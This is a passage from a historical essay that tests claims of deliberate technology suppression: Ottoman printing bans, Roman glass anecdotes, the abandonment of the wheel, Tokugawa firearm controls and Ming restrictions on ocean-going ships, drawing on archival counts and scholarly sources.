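Historians had mentioned four Ottoman bans on printing, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about it, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been forcing open their shipments and taking the goods for little or nothing. In the other decree, from 1727, Ahmed III gave Müteferrika permission to print.

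Both decrees survive in printed books. The Medici Press in Rome put Murad's at the back of its Arabic edition of Euclid in 1594, and Müteferrika put Ahmed's in his first publication, a dictionary. Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika used the decree to promote his press. This weakens the sceptical case a little, because printers have good reason to publish a decree that permits their work but not one that bans it.

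The earliest known mention of the bans dates from 1584, a century after the first. André Thevet, a French Franciscan, wrote in a chapter on Gutenberg that in 1483 Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet cited no document. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and his reputation was poor. According to Blair, he was sick throughout a journey to Brazil, and the ghostwriter of his account of it sued him for not giving credit.

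The story changed as people repeated it. Thevet's date of 1483 became 1485 in many later books. The ban he described applied to *using* printed books. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes at length a Scottish magazine of 1848 that still described it that way. Modern historians usually quote a version that makes practising printing the capital crime.

In the late eighteenth century, an official of the French royal library cited Selim's order from manuscript notes that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspected that the real source was again Thevet. Nineteenth-century Ottoman historians took up the theme of resistance to printing, and in the twentieth century Bernard Lewis, a leading British-American historian of the Middle East, endorsed the claim that printing had been banned. An Arabic translation of his work then spread the claim among Arabic readers. A reader could find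 the ban in both European and Middle Eastern books and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Some early witnesses denied that the Ottomans had banned printing. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew Turkish and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, wrote that the Turks did not print, but not because anyone prohibited it, "as is commonly believed". A Venetian envoy also denied the ban in 1688, although the English writer Paul Rycaut had said twenty years earlier that there was one.

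The missing decree is weak evidence against the ban, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, as a Turkish scholar pointed out in 1916. A genuine order of 1483 or 1515 could have been lost with the rest. The case that no ban existed therefore rests on the claim's weak origins and on the witnesses who denied it. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, credit Schwartz with showing that there never was a ban. In her own summary, Schwartz drew the safer conclusion that the sources available today do not support the notion.

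### The presses that the sultans left alone

Jewish refugees were printing in Constantinople by 1493. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) describes an Armenian, Abgar of Tokat, who learned printing in Italy and printed six books in the city between 1567 and 1569. In 1627 a Greek monk, Nicodemus Metaxas, opened a press that printed three books. Sabev knows of no surviving permit for any of these presses and thinks non-Muslims probably did not need one.

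The government did close some presses. In January 1628 soldiers destroyed the Greek press after Jesuits, backed by the French embassy, persuaded the court that it was hostile to Islam. In 1701 the authorities shut an Armenian press for spreading Catholic doctrine among members of the Armenian Church. They inspected the other Armenian presses and left them alone, on the ground that printing had long been common among Armenians. In both cases the authorities objected to particular books, and rival Christians had an interest in the outcome.

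Arabic script was more sensitive. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported that the city's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. Nicolas de Nicolay, another French traveller of the period, wrote that the printers worked in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew, but could not print Turkish or Arabic. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned a book partly in Arabic and expected to set that part in Hebrew letters, because the Turks did not want Arabic type.

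These witnesses are more reliable than Thevet because they describe the practice of their own time and broadly agree. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that the legend of a general ban grew out of this narrower restriction. Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?* quotes an essay by Anton Howes, a historian of invention, who reached a similar view because nearly all the evidence of suppression concerns non-Muslim printers. Even the narrower rule was not absolute, since a Christian bishop printed religious books in Arabic type in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711, well before Müteferrika began.

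So there probably was some suppression, aimed at certain people printing in one script. It does not explain why Muslims themselves printed nothing.

### Why Muslims printed so late

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation. In the 1590s the Medici Press printed handsome Arabic editions of works by Muslim scholars, including Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, and tried to sell them in the East. An eighteenth-century inventory still lists 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna, 1,129 of a geography and 1,967 of an edition of Euclid. Antoine Galland, the French translator of the *Arabian Nights*, saw the printed Avicenna in an Istanbul bookshop in the 1670s. The bookseller had long been unable to sell it, although it was far cheaper than the manuscript copies he did sell.

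Foreign books are an imperfect test, because European editions in Arabic script were often full of errors, which may have made readers distrust them. But manuscripts were also plentiful. Students and scholars copied their own, endowed libraries lent them, and dealers sold them second-hand. *Meaningful Mediums* (Schwartz 2015), a study of nineteenth-century Cairo, argues that printing spread once people had practical uses for it. The government printed from the 1820s, private firms from the 1850s, and both drew on the existing manuscript trade.

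Arabic script raised the cost of printing. Its letters join and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Howes compares a European type case, about three feet wide with some 150 compartments, with an early Ottoman one that reportedly measured eighteen feet and had 900. Typesetters had to walk up and down it to compose a page. Printers in Italy managed Arabic type in the sixteenth century, so the difficulty was not prohibitive, but high costs and few buyers would have made printing a poor business.

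Many travellers blamed the scribes. Marsigli wrote that Istanbul had ninety thousand copyists and that the Turks refused printing to protect the copyists' living. The figure is hard to believe for a city of well under a million people. But a German-language account of 1747 gives the theory some support. It reports that a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (reigned 1648–1687) failed because of opposition from scribes and scholars, not because of any law.

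Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, disputes the view that scribes and religious scholars opposed the press. Two senior judges revived Müteferrika's press after his death, and a professor at a religious college was the first director of the Imperial Press, founded in 1797. Calligraphers helped make printed books look right to readers used to manuscripts. All this happened after a sultan had approved printing, though, and scribes and scholars might well have resisted the press as a rival in 1680 even if they were willing to work for it in 1797.

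Müteferrika offered a simpler explanation in 1726. He wrote that Ottoman statesmen had often thought of starting a press but had nobody who knew the craft. That cannot be quite right, because Jewish and Armenian printers were working in the same city, and he hired some of them himself. Someone may also have tried printing earlier. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes receipts for the poll tax on non-Muslims, printed from woodblocks in the 1690s. Either the government ordered them or forgers made them.

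Religious authority mattered most for the holiest books. Müteferrika's permission excluded Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an and the traditions of the Prophet. But his own petition had already left those subjects out, so it is unclear whether the sultan imposed the limit or Müteferrika never wanted to print such books. Later restrictions are much better documented. In 1825 the government followed an earlier case in which it had stopped the sale of Qur'ans printed in Russia and sent them back. Printing or trading in the Qur'an was forbidden, according to an official document of 1872, and the first officially approved printed edition appeared in 1874. So there was an Ottoman printing ban, but it covered only the Qur'an, and the evidence for it comes from the nineteenth century.

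### Guns, print and the sultan's revenue

The most developed opposing account is *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, in which the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that sultans restricted printing because it threatened the people who made their rule seem legitimate.

In their model, a ruler wants as much revenue as possible. Society produces a surplus *S*₀, and a new technology multiplies it by θ, where θ = 1 means that nobody uses the technology and θ* is its most productive use. The share the ruler can collect depends on how willingly people pay, which depends in turn on legitimacy. That share is β₀e^(γθ), so revenue is

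*R*(θ) = β₀*S*₀θe^(γθ).

The number γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. Revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is above zero, which gives three possible policies.

| Effect on legitimacy | Condition | Policy that maximises revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, or only slightly harmful | γ > −1/θ* | Allow every use |
| Moderately harmful | −1 < γ < −1/θ* | Allow uses up to θ = −1/γ |
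| Very harmful | γ < −1 | Allow none |

Suppose free use would triple the surplus, so that θ* = 3, and γ = −0.5. In units of β₀*S*₀, the ruler collects 0.61 if nobody uses the technology, 0.67 if everyone uses it freely and 0.74 if he limits its use to θ = 2. He is better off with limited use than with either extreme, although society would be richest with free use.

The sultans adopted guns readily because guns won territory to tax and made it easier to force people to pay. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and by the middle of the sixteenth century most of the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. Printing was a greater risk because religious scholars taught mostly by word of mouth and used their standing to encourage loyalty to the sultan. If people could learn from cheap books, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would lose some of his ability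 to tax. Hebrew and Armenian books did not pose this danger. By the eighteenth century, the economists argue, corruption and a few dominant families had damaged the scholars' reputation, while local notables had become more useful to the sultan, so he had less to lose from allowing print.

The three authors accept that nobody has shown the famous edict to be authentic. They still argue that some severe restriction must have existed, because the decree of 1727 describes printing as a technique to be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. Pearse, who quotes the whole text, also thinks there was in effect a ban. But the image fits the arrival of a new technique as well as it fits the end of a ban, and Ahmed revoked no earlier order in the decree. The chief religious judge was asked whether holy law permitted printing, which suggests that the question was still open. The lack of locally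 printed books cannot prove that a ban caused it, because that lack is what needs explaining.

The model can hold without a formal ban, because it requires only that Muslims expected the sultan to object. Müteferrika sought both a legal opinion and a decree before he printed, while Jewish and Armenian printers apparently needed neither, which suggests that Muslims did expect objections. Such an expectation can deter people even when it is mistaken, as belief in a nonexistent ban on sawmills did in England.

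The model still has two weaknesses. First, nobody has measured γ, and the economists infer that printing threatened legitimacy partly from the restrictions that this threat is meant to explain. Second, they assume that printing would have raised the surplus substantially, which is hard to reconcile with how few books appeared once the sultan allowed it. A simpler explanation for the contrast with guns is that the state bought cannon for its own use, whereas a printer had to find private customers. The model best explains the narrower policy that the documents support, which allowed the printing of dictionaries and histories but not of sacred texts.

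### The emperor and the unbreakable glass

The Roman anecdotes are much less well supported than the Ottoman case, which involves a real technology and a real delay. Three ancient authors tell the story of the unbreakable glass, and their accounts, read in translation, agree on little.

| Author | Date of writing | Emperor | What the inventor does | His fate | Emperor's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
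| Petronius, *Satyricon* | Probably the 60s AD | "Caesar", unnamed | Throws a glass bowl on the floor and hammers out the dent | Caesar has him beheaded | Gold would become as cheap as mud |
| Pliny the Elder, *Natural History* | 70s AD | Tiberius | Devises a flexible glass | Someone destroys his workshop | Copper, silver and gold would lose value |
| Cassius Dio, *Roman History* | Early third century | Tiberius | Drops a cup and makes it whole with his hands | Tiberius has him killed | Apparently envy |

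In Petronius, the speaker is Trimalchio, a rich and ignorant former slave who tells tall stories at his own dinner party. Dio, writing about two centuries after the event, says the inventor was an architect whom a jealous Tiberius had already banished for straightening a leaning colonnade. Dio's version does not mention the price of gold.

Only the three stories suggest that there was an order. If there was one, it applied to a single workshop or a single man, and enforcement was perfect only because the inventor, in Petronius, had told nobody else his secret. It is impossible to say whether the glass would have spread, since archaeologists have found no Roman glass that dents like metal. If the emperors wanted to protect the value of metals from glass, they had little success, because ordinary glassmaking flourished in the same century. Blown glass, a recent invention, was making cups cheap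 across the empire, and Pliny also mentions a new kind of glass from Nero's reign, two small cups of which sold for 6,000 sesterces.

Vespasian's refusal of a column-hauling device is more plausible. Suetonius tells the story in a chapter about the emperor's generosity, alongside his salaries for teachers of rhetoric and gifts to poets and artists, to show that Vespasian rewarded talent. The emperor only declined to use the device, so there was nothing to enforce. Suetonius does not say how it worked, so nobody can judge how widely others would have used it. The refusal did not extend to other labour-saving machines. A relief from the tomb of the Haterii, a Roman family, carved within a few decades of Vespasian's death, shows a building crane driven by men walking inside a large wheel.

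### Did the ancient world need an explanation?

Writers keep returning to these two anecdotes because they seem to explain why Rome had no industrial revolution. In *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965), the classic statement of the problem, the historian Moses Finley argued that the Greeks and Romans developed few new techniques for such a long-lived and rich civilisation, and often failed to exploit the ones they had. He attributed this mainly to values and institutions. Wealthy landowners, he argued, sought status and a secure income and had little interest in making production more efficient.

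Finley used the glass story in *The Ancient Economy* (1973) without judging whether it was true. He noted that the inventor went to the emperor for a reward, whereas a modern inventor would have looked for an investor, and that none of the ancient authors found this odd. His argument holds even if the story is false, because a false story can still be good evidence of what its tellers took for granted.

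The archaeologist Kevin Greene replied in 2000 with an article whose title echoed Finley's. He objected that Finley had relied too much on literary texts, whose upper-class authors seldom wrote about workshops, and he drew on the growing evidence from excavations. An important example was the watermill, which scholars of Finley's generation believed the Romans had known about for centuries but hardly used. Archaeologists have since identified many mills from the early empire. At Barbegal, near Arles, sixteen waterwheels drove a flour-milling complex in the second century.

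Greene's reply shows that much of the stagnation the anecdotes are supposed to explain did not happen. It does not show that Rome was close to industrialising, and Finley could still be right that investment seldom went into invention. Where a technique did fail to spread, its cost and the available alternatives are better explanations to consider first than an emperor's anger.

### How the Middle East gave up the wheel

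No one has to order a society to abandon a technology, even one it has used for thousands of years. The historian Richard Bulliet described the best example in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975). Carts and chariots were common in the ancient Middle East, but they had largely disappeared from its roads by about the time of the seventh-century Arab conquests, and they did not return in numbers until Europeans reintroduced them in modern times.

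Bulliet argues that camels replaced wagons because they were cheaper. He cites an edict of AD 301 in which the emperor Diocletian capped the charge for a wagon carrying 1,200 Roman pounds at 20 denarii a mile, and for a camel carrying 600 pounds at 8. At those rates, moving 1,200 pounds a mile cost 20 denarii by wagon and 16 by camel, a saving of a fifth. Camels also needed neither paved roads nor scarce timber, and one man could lead several of them. A better saddle had earlier made the desert tribes who bred camels stronger in war and trade, which brought the animals into the ordinary economy.

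People in the region still used waterwheels and potter's wheels, so they had not forgotten the wheel. Their abandonment of carts was a full renunciation, but nobody had suppressed carts. A later writer who knew only that carts had been used and then almost disappeared for a thousand years could easily have assumed that a caliph had banned them.

Printing had similarly died out in Egypt, where craftsmen used carved blocks to print amulets with verses from the Qur'an between the tenth and thirteenth centuries. Sabev suggests that the method was simply inefficient. Muslims in the Middle East had therefore printed sacred text and stopped long before Bayezid, and Sabev's explanation doesn't require a decree.

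### Why the stories last

A ban is easier to tell as a story than a price difference because it has a ruler, a date and a penalty. Writers can attribute centuries in which little changed to a single decision, and pass judgement on it. Blair and Zeghal point out that the story of an Ottoman printing ban suited both Europeans, who could cite it as proof of Eastern backwardness, and Egyptian nationalists, who could present nineteenth-century presses as the start of a modern age for which they deserved the credit. The Ottoman statesman and historian Ahmed Cevdet used the exclusion of religious books from Müteferrika's press to argue that a modern country had to limit the influence of religion.

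Admirers of restraint also have a motive to believe these stories. Perrin was thinking of nuclear arms and needed an example of a society that had given up a weapon. People who tell such a story as a warning or an inspiration gain little by checking whether the decree existed.

Sceptics can also be biased. Blair observes that historians of printing saw what they wanted to see, and that her own colleagues surely do too. Schwartz disliked the question of why the Ottomans took so long to print, because it treats the European experience as the normal one. That is a fair complaint about much of the older literature, but one can ask the question without assuming that everyone should have copied Gutenberg. In the mid-seventeenth century, at least one Ottoman scholar, the geographer Kātib Çelebi, complained that it was difficult to illustrate even a single page of his atlas because nobody printed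 in his country.

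## Whether Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms

The Tokugawa shoguns issued many genuine orders about guns that still survive, unlike the decrees said to have banned Ottoman printing, which nobody can find. None of the orders that historians cite banned guns across the country, and even Perrin did not say that one had. They regulated who could own a gun, what the owner could shoot at, where gunsmiths could work and which officials had to be told about a sale. Whether Japan gave up firearms therefore depends on the combined effect of these rules, and the surviving gun counts and order books give a fairly good idea of it.

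### The sword hunt of 1588

The order people cite most often is older than the shogunate. Hideyoshi's sword hunt decree of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over swords, short swords, bows, spears and guns. But the next article, as Enomoto points out, mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials collected mostly those. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another, made at Senboku in 1590, includes 26 guns among more than 3,000 weapons.

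Hideyoshi wanted people to be able to tell warriors from farmers by the two swords a warrior wore at his belt. Owning a gun did not affect a farmer's rank, and other orders from Hideyoshi's time allowed villagers to keep guns for shooting boar and deer. Local lords also applied the decree as they saw fit. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, the lord of Kumamoto, required villagers to carry short swords and penalised those who did not.

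### Guns in the villages

Perrin dated the turn away from guns to 1637, when thousands of villagers in western Japan rebelled. The government needed an estimated 120,000 men to defeat them, perhaps partly because the rebels hunted every day and were practised shots. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate replaced him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor returned the guns in 1639. The shogunate is unlikely to have allowed this if it had just decided to rid the country of firearms.

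Other counts from Enomoto support the same conclusion. Villagers in part of Kumamoto had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third in years when Japan was supposedly giving them up. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two households, and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had over 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200.

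The usual estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide. The historian David Howell took this figure from Sugawa, a writer on the matchlock, but warned that Sugawa had based it on the number of samurai, so the real total could be far higher. Domain surveys suggest that it was far higher. Inspectors found about 5,900 guns in Owari and 15,000 in Kishū, which together make at least a tenth of the national estimate, and Japan had more than two hundred domains.

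The same surveys show that guns were common in villages and that the authorities confiscated many of them. A breakdown for Matsumoto, apparently of the 1687 count, lists 1,040 guns, of which officials confiscated 500. Of the 540 that villagers kept, 439 were for frightening animals off the crops, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. In Owari and Kishū, officials took slightly more than half of the guns they found.

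The rules behind these surveys developed gradually. In 1657 the shogunate restricted guns in the Kantō, the region around its capital at Edo (now Tokyo), to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops. It ordered licences for hunters in 1661 and had to repeat the order in 1675. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended such controls to the rest of the country as part of his laws against cruelty to animals. These rules regulated ownership, and villages handled the daily administration. Farmers' guns nominally belonged to the lord, who lent them out under licence. Enomoto describes one village that refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted.

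Enforcement was patchy. When inspectors searched the Kantō in the late 1830s, they found unregistered guns in 498 villages. They mostly registered the guns and did not punish the owners. In the village of Sanbagawa, officials preparing for the inspection counted 94 guns, then found six more in a second count.

Villagers almost entirely stopped shooting people. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in quarrels over land or water. It later forbade lords to fire on protesting villagers unless the villagers had used guns first. Protesters sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. Historians have described this as an informal bargain, in which each side held back because the other did. It lasted until the last decades of the shogunate, when armed gangs roamed the countryside and villagers began to use guns against them. The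 nearest modern parallel is nuclear weapons, which states have kept but long refrained from using.

### The village that made the shogun's guns

Perrin's case depends more on gunmaking than on gun ownership. In his account, the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths at Nagahama in 1607 (in Kunitomo, a village now part of the city) and then kept their orders for guns low. Officials told them not to travel to other provinces or share their methods, and to report to Edo before selling a gun. By 1632 the shogunate had also appointed magistrates to supervise the making of powder and ammunition.

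An early order to the Kunitomo gunsmiths survives only in a doubtful copy. Murase (村瀬), in *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student thesis on the smiths, quotes this letter of 1608, in which a Tokugawa official complains that smiths have been leaving to work elsewhere, offers them pay, and calls them home to finish the shogunate's guns quickly. Kunitomo's leading families submitted the copy in 1812, during a lawsuit over their privileges. They may have embellished it, because it promises stipends to four village elders, and the system of four elders did not begin until after 1633. If the letter's main message is genuine, the Tokugawa tied the smiths to the village because they wanted more guns, a few years before their last great siege at Osaka in 1614–1615.

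According to Murase, the smiths whom Perrin described as being paid by the shogun to do nothing were asking for work. The shogunate granted their village a stipend of 174 *koku* of rice a year, a koku being roughly what one person ate in a year. The leaders kept 90 koku, and the ordinary smiths could barely live on the rest. The village asked for gun orders, but an official refused. It then offered to give up the stipend in return for orders, and the shogunate agreed to take guns worth 580 koku every year, which turned the smiths from retainers into contractors.

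The shogunate still expected deliveries of guns long afterwards. In 1785 a Kunitomo elder returned from a year's duty in Edo with only 100 of the 300 *ryō* (gold coins) that the shogunate paid the village each year. The other elders told the shogunate that they would have to suspend that year's delivery. Officials treated the matter as a private quarrel until the guns failed to arrive. They then arrested the elder who had been in Edo, and he died in prison in 1787.

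### Checking the Nagahama figures

Writers who argue that output collapsed often quote two sets of numbers from a 1962 history by Arima Seihō. Gunsmiths in Nagahama made 53 large matchlocks and 334 small ones between 1625 and 1673, and 34 large and 250 small between 1706 and 1714. The later numbers are smaller, but they cover nine years rather than 49, so if these are totals for each period, yearly output quadrupled.

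These figures are probably not totals. lupusyonderboy, following Perrin, presents nearly the same numbers as standing orders, which the smiths filled by making large guns one year and small ones the next.

| How to read the numbers | Guns a year, earlier period | Guns a year, later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for 1625–1673 and 1706–1714 | 7.9 | 31.6 | Four times as many |
| Standing orders, filled in alternate years | 193.5 | 142.5 | About a quarter fewer |

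Prices support the second reading. Murase reports that the shogunate's order for 1672 was worth 501 ryō. If Kunitomo made eight guns a year, each cost more than 60 ryō. In 1751 smiths in Sakai, the other great gunmaking centre, repaired 150 guns for 108 ryō, or about 0.7 ryō each, and a new gun can hardly have cost ninety times as much as a repair. If Kunitomo made 193 guns a year, each cost about 2.6 ryō, which is much more believable. The shogunate also ordered a hundred guns in 1633 alone, more than a quarter of the supposed total for half a century.

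The difference matters because some writers add the two sets together and conclude that Nagahama made only 671 guns between 1625 and 1714. If the smiths filled standing orders of this size throughout those ninety years, they made between 13,000 and 17,000. The value of the orders fell after 1672, to 300 ryō and at times 200. Kunitomo's business with the shogunate therefore shrank by roughly half, which was hard on the smiths but did not end gunmaking.

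### Boom, slump and revival in Sakai

Guns could also be made legally outside Nagahama. Sakai, a port near Osaka under the shogunate's direct rule, had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths in the 1690s, who took orders from lords all over Japan. Under rules of 1696, they had to report any order for a gun with a bore of about 18.7 millimetres or more at once, and orders for smaller guns monthly. At the end of each year, the heads of the trade had to submit a ledger of orders, repairs and guns sold over the counter. The trade was closely supervised, but the over-the-counter sales show that it was not a state monopoly.

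English-language works give Sakai's output for 1688–1704 as either about 500 guns or fewer than fifty, citing the same page of a 2007 book by the historian Udagawa Takehisa for both figures. Such figures go back to a register of 1694. Yabuta (藪田, 2023), in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, a study of Sakai's blade smiths and gunsmiths, reports that the register shows yearly orders dropping below 500 by this time, so "fewer than fifty" is probably a mistake for "fewer than 500".

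The register records orders rather than finished guns, and it does not separate new guns from repairs. Later records are better. The Inoue family's workshop, the only gunsmith's house of the period still standing in Japan, kept its order books from 1752 to 1871, and researchers began to study them in 2014.

| Years | What the record counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1652–1694 | All orders in Sakai, including repairs | 3,883 in 1653; 2,483 in 1657; under 500 a year by the 1690s |
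| 1708–1742 | Orders in the sixteen years with surviving entries | New guns in only four years, 40–50 at a time; repairs mostly 50–100 |
| 1752–1840s | New guns ordered from the Inoue workshop | From about 30 a year to over 200 |
| 1861–1863 | All orders in Sakai | Over 1,500 |

Sakai was therefore busiest in the middle of the seventeenth century, well after Perrin's date of 1637. By one estimate, its smiths made 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s. A severe slump came later, when at least 70 smiths shared 500 orders a year, or about seven each. Yabuta grants that the title of Perrin's book suits these figures. For the next half-century, the smiths lived mainly by repairing old guns.

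The revival is harder to measure. The Inoue workshop's growth could have come at its neighbours' expense, since Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, notes that Sakai's five old gunmaking houses declined while the Inoue prospered. But the trade as a whole was doing well by 1842, when nineteen houses served 239 lords and senior retainers of the shogun. The figure of 1,500 for 1861–1863 could be a three-year total or a yearly number. If it is a total, the yearly average was no better than in the slump of the 1690s; if it is yearly, output was three times as high. The yearly reading fits better, since the Inoue alone had been receiving over 200 new orders a year two decades earlier.

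### Peace or policy

Astroth attributes the decline to deliberate suppression, while his critics attribute it to peace. Neither explanation fits the dates neatly, because the move to Nagahama in 1607, the fall of Osaka in 1615 and the end of the rebellion in 1638 all came before Sakai's best years. If lords had stopped wanting guns as soon as the wars ended, or if the first restrictions had cut off supply, the smiths should have been idle by the 1650s.

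The fall in production that followed matches the timing of the later controls. According to the historian Tsukamoto Manabu, the two steepest drops came around 1673, after the new rules for the Kantō, and around 1704, after Tsunayoshi had extended them to the whole country. Illegal dealing also supports Astroth, since nobody would have risked it if guns had gone out of use. Villagers who could not get a licensed gun, or could not wait for one, bought from secret makers and sellers.

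The trade in repairs suggests that the lords, unlike the villagers, needed few new guns. The lord of Takatori sent 349 guns to Sakai for repair in four batches between 1710 and 1742. He evidently wanted working guns, and repairing those he owned was the cheapest way to have them. The shogunate expected lords to be armed. In 1633 the lord of Mibu had to keep 80 guns ready to supply in case of war, and gunners marched in the processions that lords led to Edo.

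But a lord who wanted many new guns also had reason to hesitate. In 1743 the shogunate's commander at Osaka Castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 of them. Officials questioned two Sakai gunsmiths and learned that the lord had asked for 250 old guns to be mended. From then on, the smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of 50 or more. Lords surely knew that a rumour could set off an investigation, even more than a century after the last civil war. The shogunate also weakened demand indirectly by requiring lords to attend at Edo and maintain a second household there, which used up money they could have spent on weapons.

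In 1746 the shogunate loosened its rules and let Sakai's smiths make guns for farmers and hunters, as the smiths had requested. Orders from both villagers and warriors then rose at the Inoue workshop, but they took about ninety years to grow from 30 to 200 a year. This suggests that the rules had held back some demand, more than Müteferrika found for his printed books, but not a large amount. Yabuta links the later growth to the shogunate's encouragement of military training in the 1790s and to fear of Russian ships approaching from the north.

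On balance, peace and full armouries best explain why lords bought so few new guns in the early eighteenth century, while the controls mattered more for villagers. Astroth is right that the shogunate deliberately restricted the trade, but wrong that manufacturing ceased. According to MLIT, even the secret gun works at Sendai kept producing until the nineteenth century.

### Better matchlocks, but still matchlocks

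Perrin's case is strongest on how little Japanese guns improved. According to MLIT, the matchlock remained Japan's dominant firearm for more than three centuries, while newer types gradually replaced it in the West. The changes to Japanese guns were refinements of this one design. Kunitomo's smiths made barrels narrower and lighter and added screws to their locks, and from the 1840s the Inoue received more orders for heavy guns, including some that fired balls of nearly 400 grams.

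It is not clear that the shogunate kept Japan from adopting the flintlock. The rules of 1696 classified guns by bore, regardless of how they fired. Foreign flintlocks reached Japan several times but remained curiosities. The last known gift of one was from a Dutch captain to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. Matchlocks served farmers and warriors well enough. Farmers wanted a cheap tool for scaring boar, while warriors practised marksmanship as a martial art and usually wanted finer decoration on a new gun.

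In one case the shogunate did stop a new weapon. In 1818 Ikkansai, a smith from Kunitomo who was staying in Edo, saw a broken Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had failed to mend. He repaired it in about a month, drawing the parts as he went, and the next year he built his own version for a lord named Kyōgoku. Kyōgoku advised him to keep it quiet because the government might forbid it. The government did so in 1820, and Ikkansai had made fourteen by then or soon afterwards. This was outright suppression of a promising device, and it worked. But the ban came nearly two centuries after the supposed turn away from guns, so it cannot explain why Japanese smiths had not improved on the matchlock before then.

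Ikkansai was in Edo because of a lawsuit over a cannon order. In 1811 the Hikone domain had ordered a large cannon directly from him, bypassing Kunitomo's elders. The elders took the case to Edo, complaining that this broke rules dating from Ieyasu's time. The shogunate's judges ruled against the elders, finding that they had relied on their privileges and let the village decline, and jailed two of them. By then, the people most eager to enforce the old restrictions were senior gunsmiths protecting their share of the work.

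### What Perrin and Dafoe got wrong

Japan did not renounce firearms as Perrin claimed. Guns did not disappear, most of the people who had them were not soldiers, and the busiest decades of gunmaking in Sakai came after he thought the Japanese had lost interest. He was right that the shogunate restrained the trade, that orders fell steeply by 1700 and that Japan kept the matchlock long after Europe had dropped it. These facts support a much more modest claim, that a government can license a weapon and watch its makers, and that the weapon may change little for two centuries.

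Dafoe's statement that "the technology was forgotten" is also wrong. In 1855, two years after Perry's arrival, the shogunate planned to make 10,000 small arms at a new armoury in Edo, and in 1861 gunnery teachers working under contract made 8,000. Most of the Western-style muskets in Japan at this stage were Japanese copies. Japan could not have made guns on this scale by 1861 if the skill of forging barrels had been lost.

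The skill of making matchlocks disappeared later, because Japan rearmed with better weapons rather than because it gave up guns. Kunitomo's orders from the shogunate dried up after 1851, as officials turned to Western gunnery, and Sakai's fell sharply from 1865. After the Restoration, Hayashi writes, gunsmiths moved into blades and tools, and nobody makes matchlocks in the old way today. Swordsmiths are still at work, but Hayashi had to reconstruct the matchlock process with computer graphics.

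Dafoe's theory is consistent with this correction, and the order books support it in one respect. Demand for guns recovered as Russian ships came closer, half a century before Perry, as we would expect if rulers respond to threats they anticipate. But the case is a weaker example of rivals overriding restraint, because there was much less restraint to override. Japan went 216 years, from 1637 to 1853, without adopting a newer kind of gun, but for most of that time its rulers had not forbidden one.

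## Whether Ming China suppressed ocean-going ships

The popular story of Ming China conflates three policies. The court ended its own treasure voyages in the 1430s, which was the only one of the three to achieve its aim. It had already banned private overseas trade in 1371, a generation before the voyages began, and it repeatedly forbade its subjects to build seagoing ships.

The evidence is much better than for the Ottoman printing bans. Most of the orders survive in the *Veritable Records*, chronicles that officials compiled reign by reign. Siu's *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (2023) uses them to reconstruct how the voyages ended, and Wade's *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu* translates many of the entries on foreign trade. The compilers were not neutral, since they belonged to the civil service that had opposed the voyages. Two modern overviews,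 *Introduction* and *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* (2019), report other orders.

| Date | Order | Aimed at | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1371 | No unauthorised travel abroad, foreign trade or building of ocean-going junks | Private people | To "immobilize the realm"; historians usually add defence against pirates | *Introduction* |
| 1421 | No more voyages or new seagoing vessels | The state's fleet | A warning from Heaven | Siu |
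| July 1433 | Stricter enforcement of the old ban | Private people | Illegal shipbuilders were harming foreigners or turning pirate | Wade |
| 1435–1436 | Seagoing command abolished, ships scrapped or converted | The state's fleet | Better defence against pirates | Siu |
| 1457–1464 | No private building of ocean-going vessels in Zhejiang and Zhili | Private people | Piracy | *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* |
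| 1525 | Whole coast closed | Private people | Followed a violent clash between two Japanese trade missions in 1523 | *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* |

### How the voyages ended

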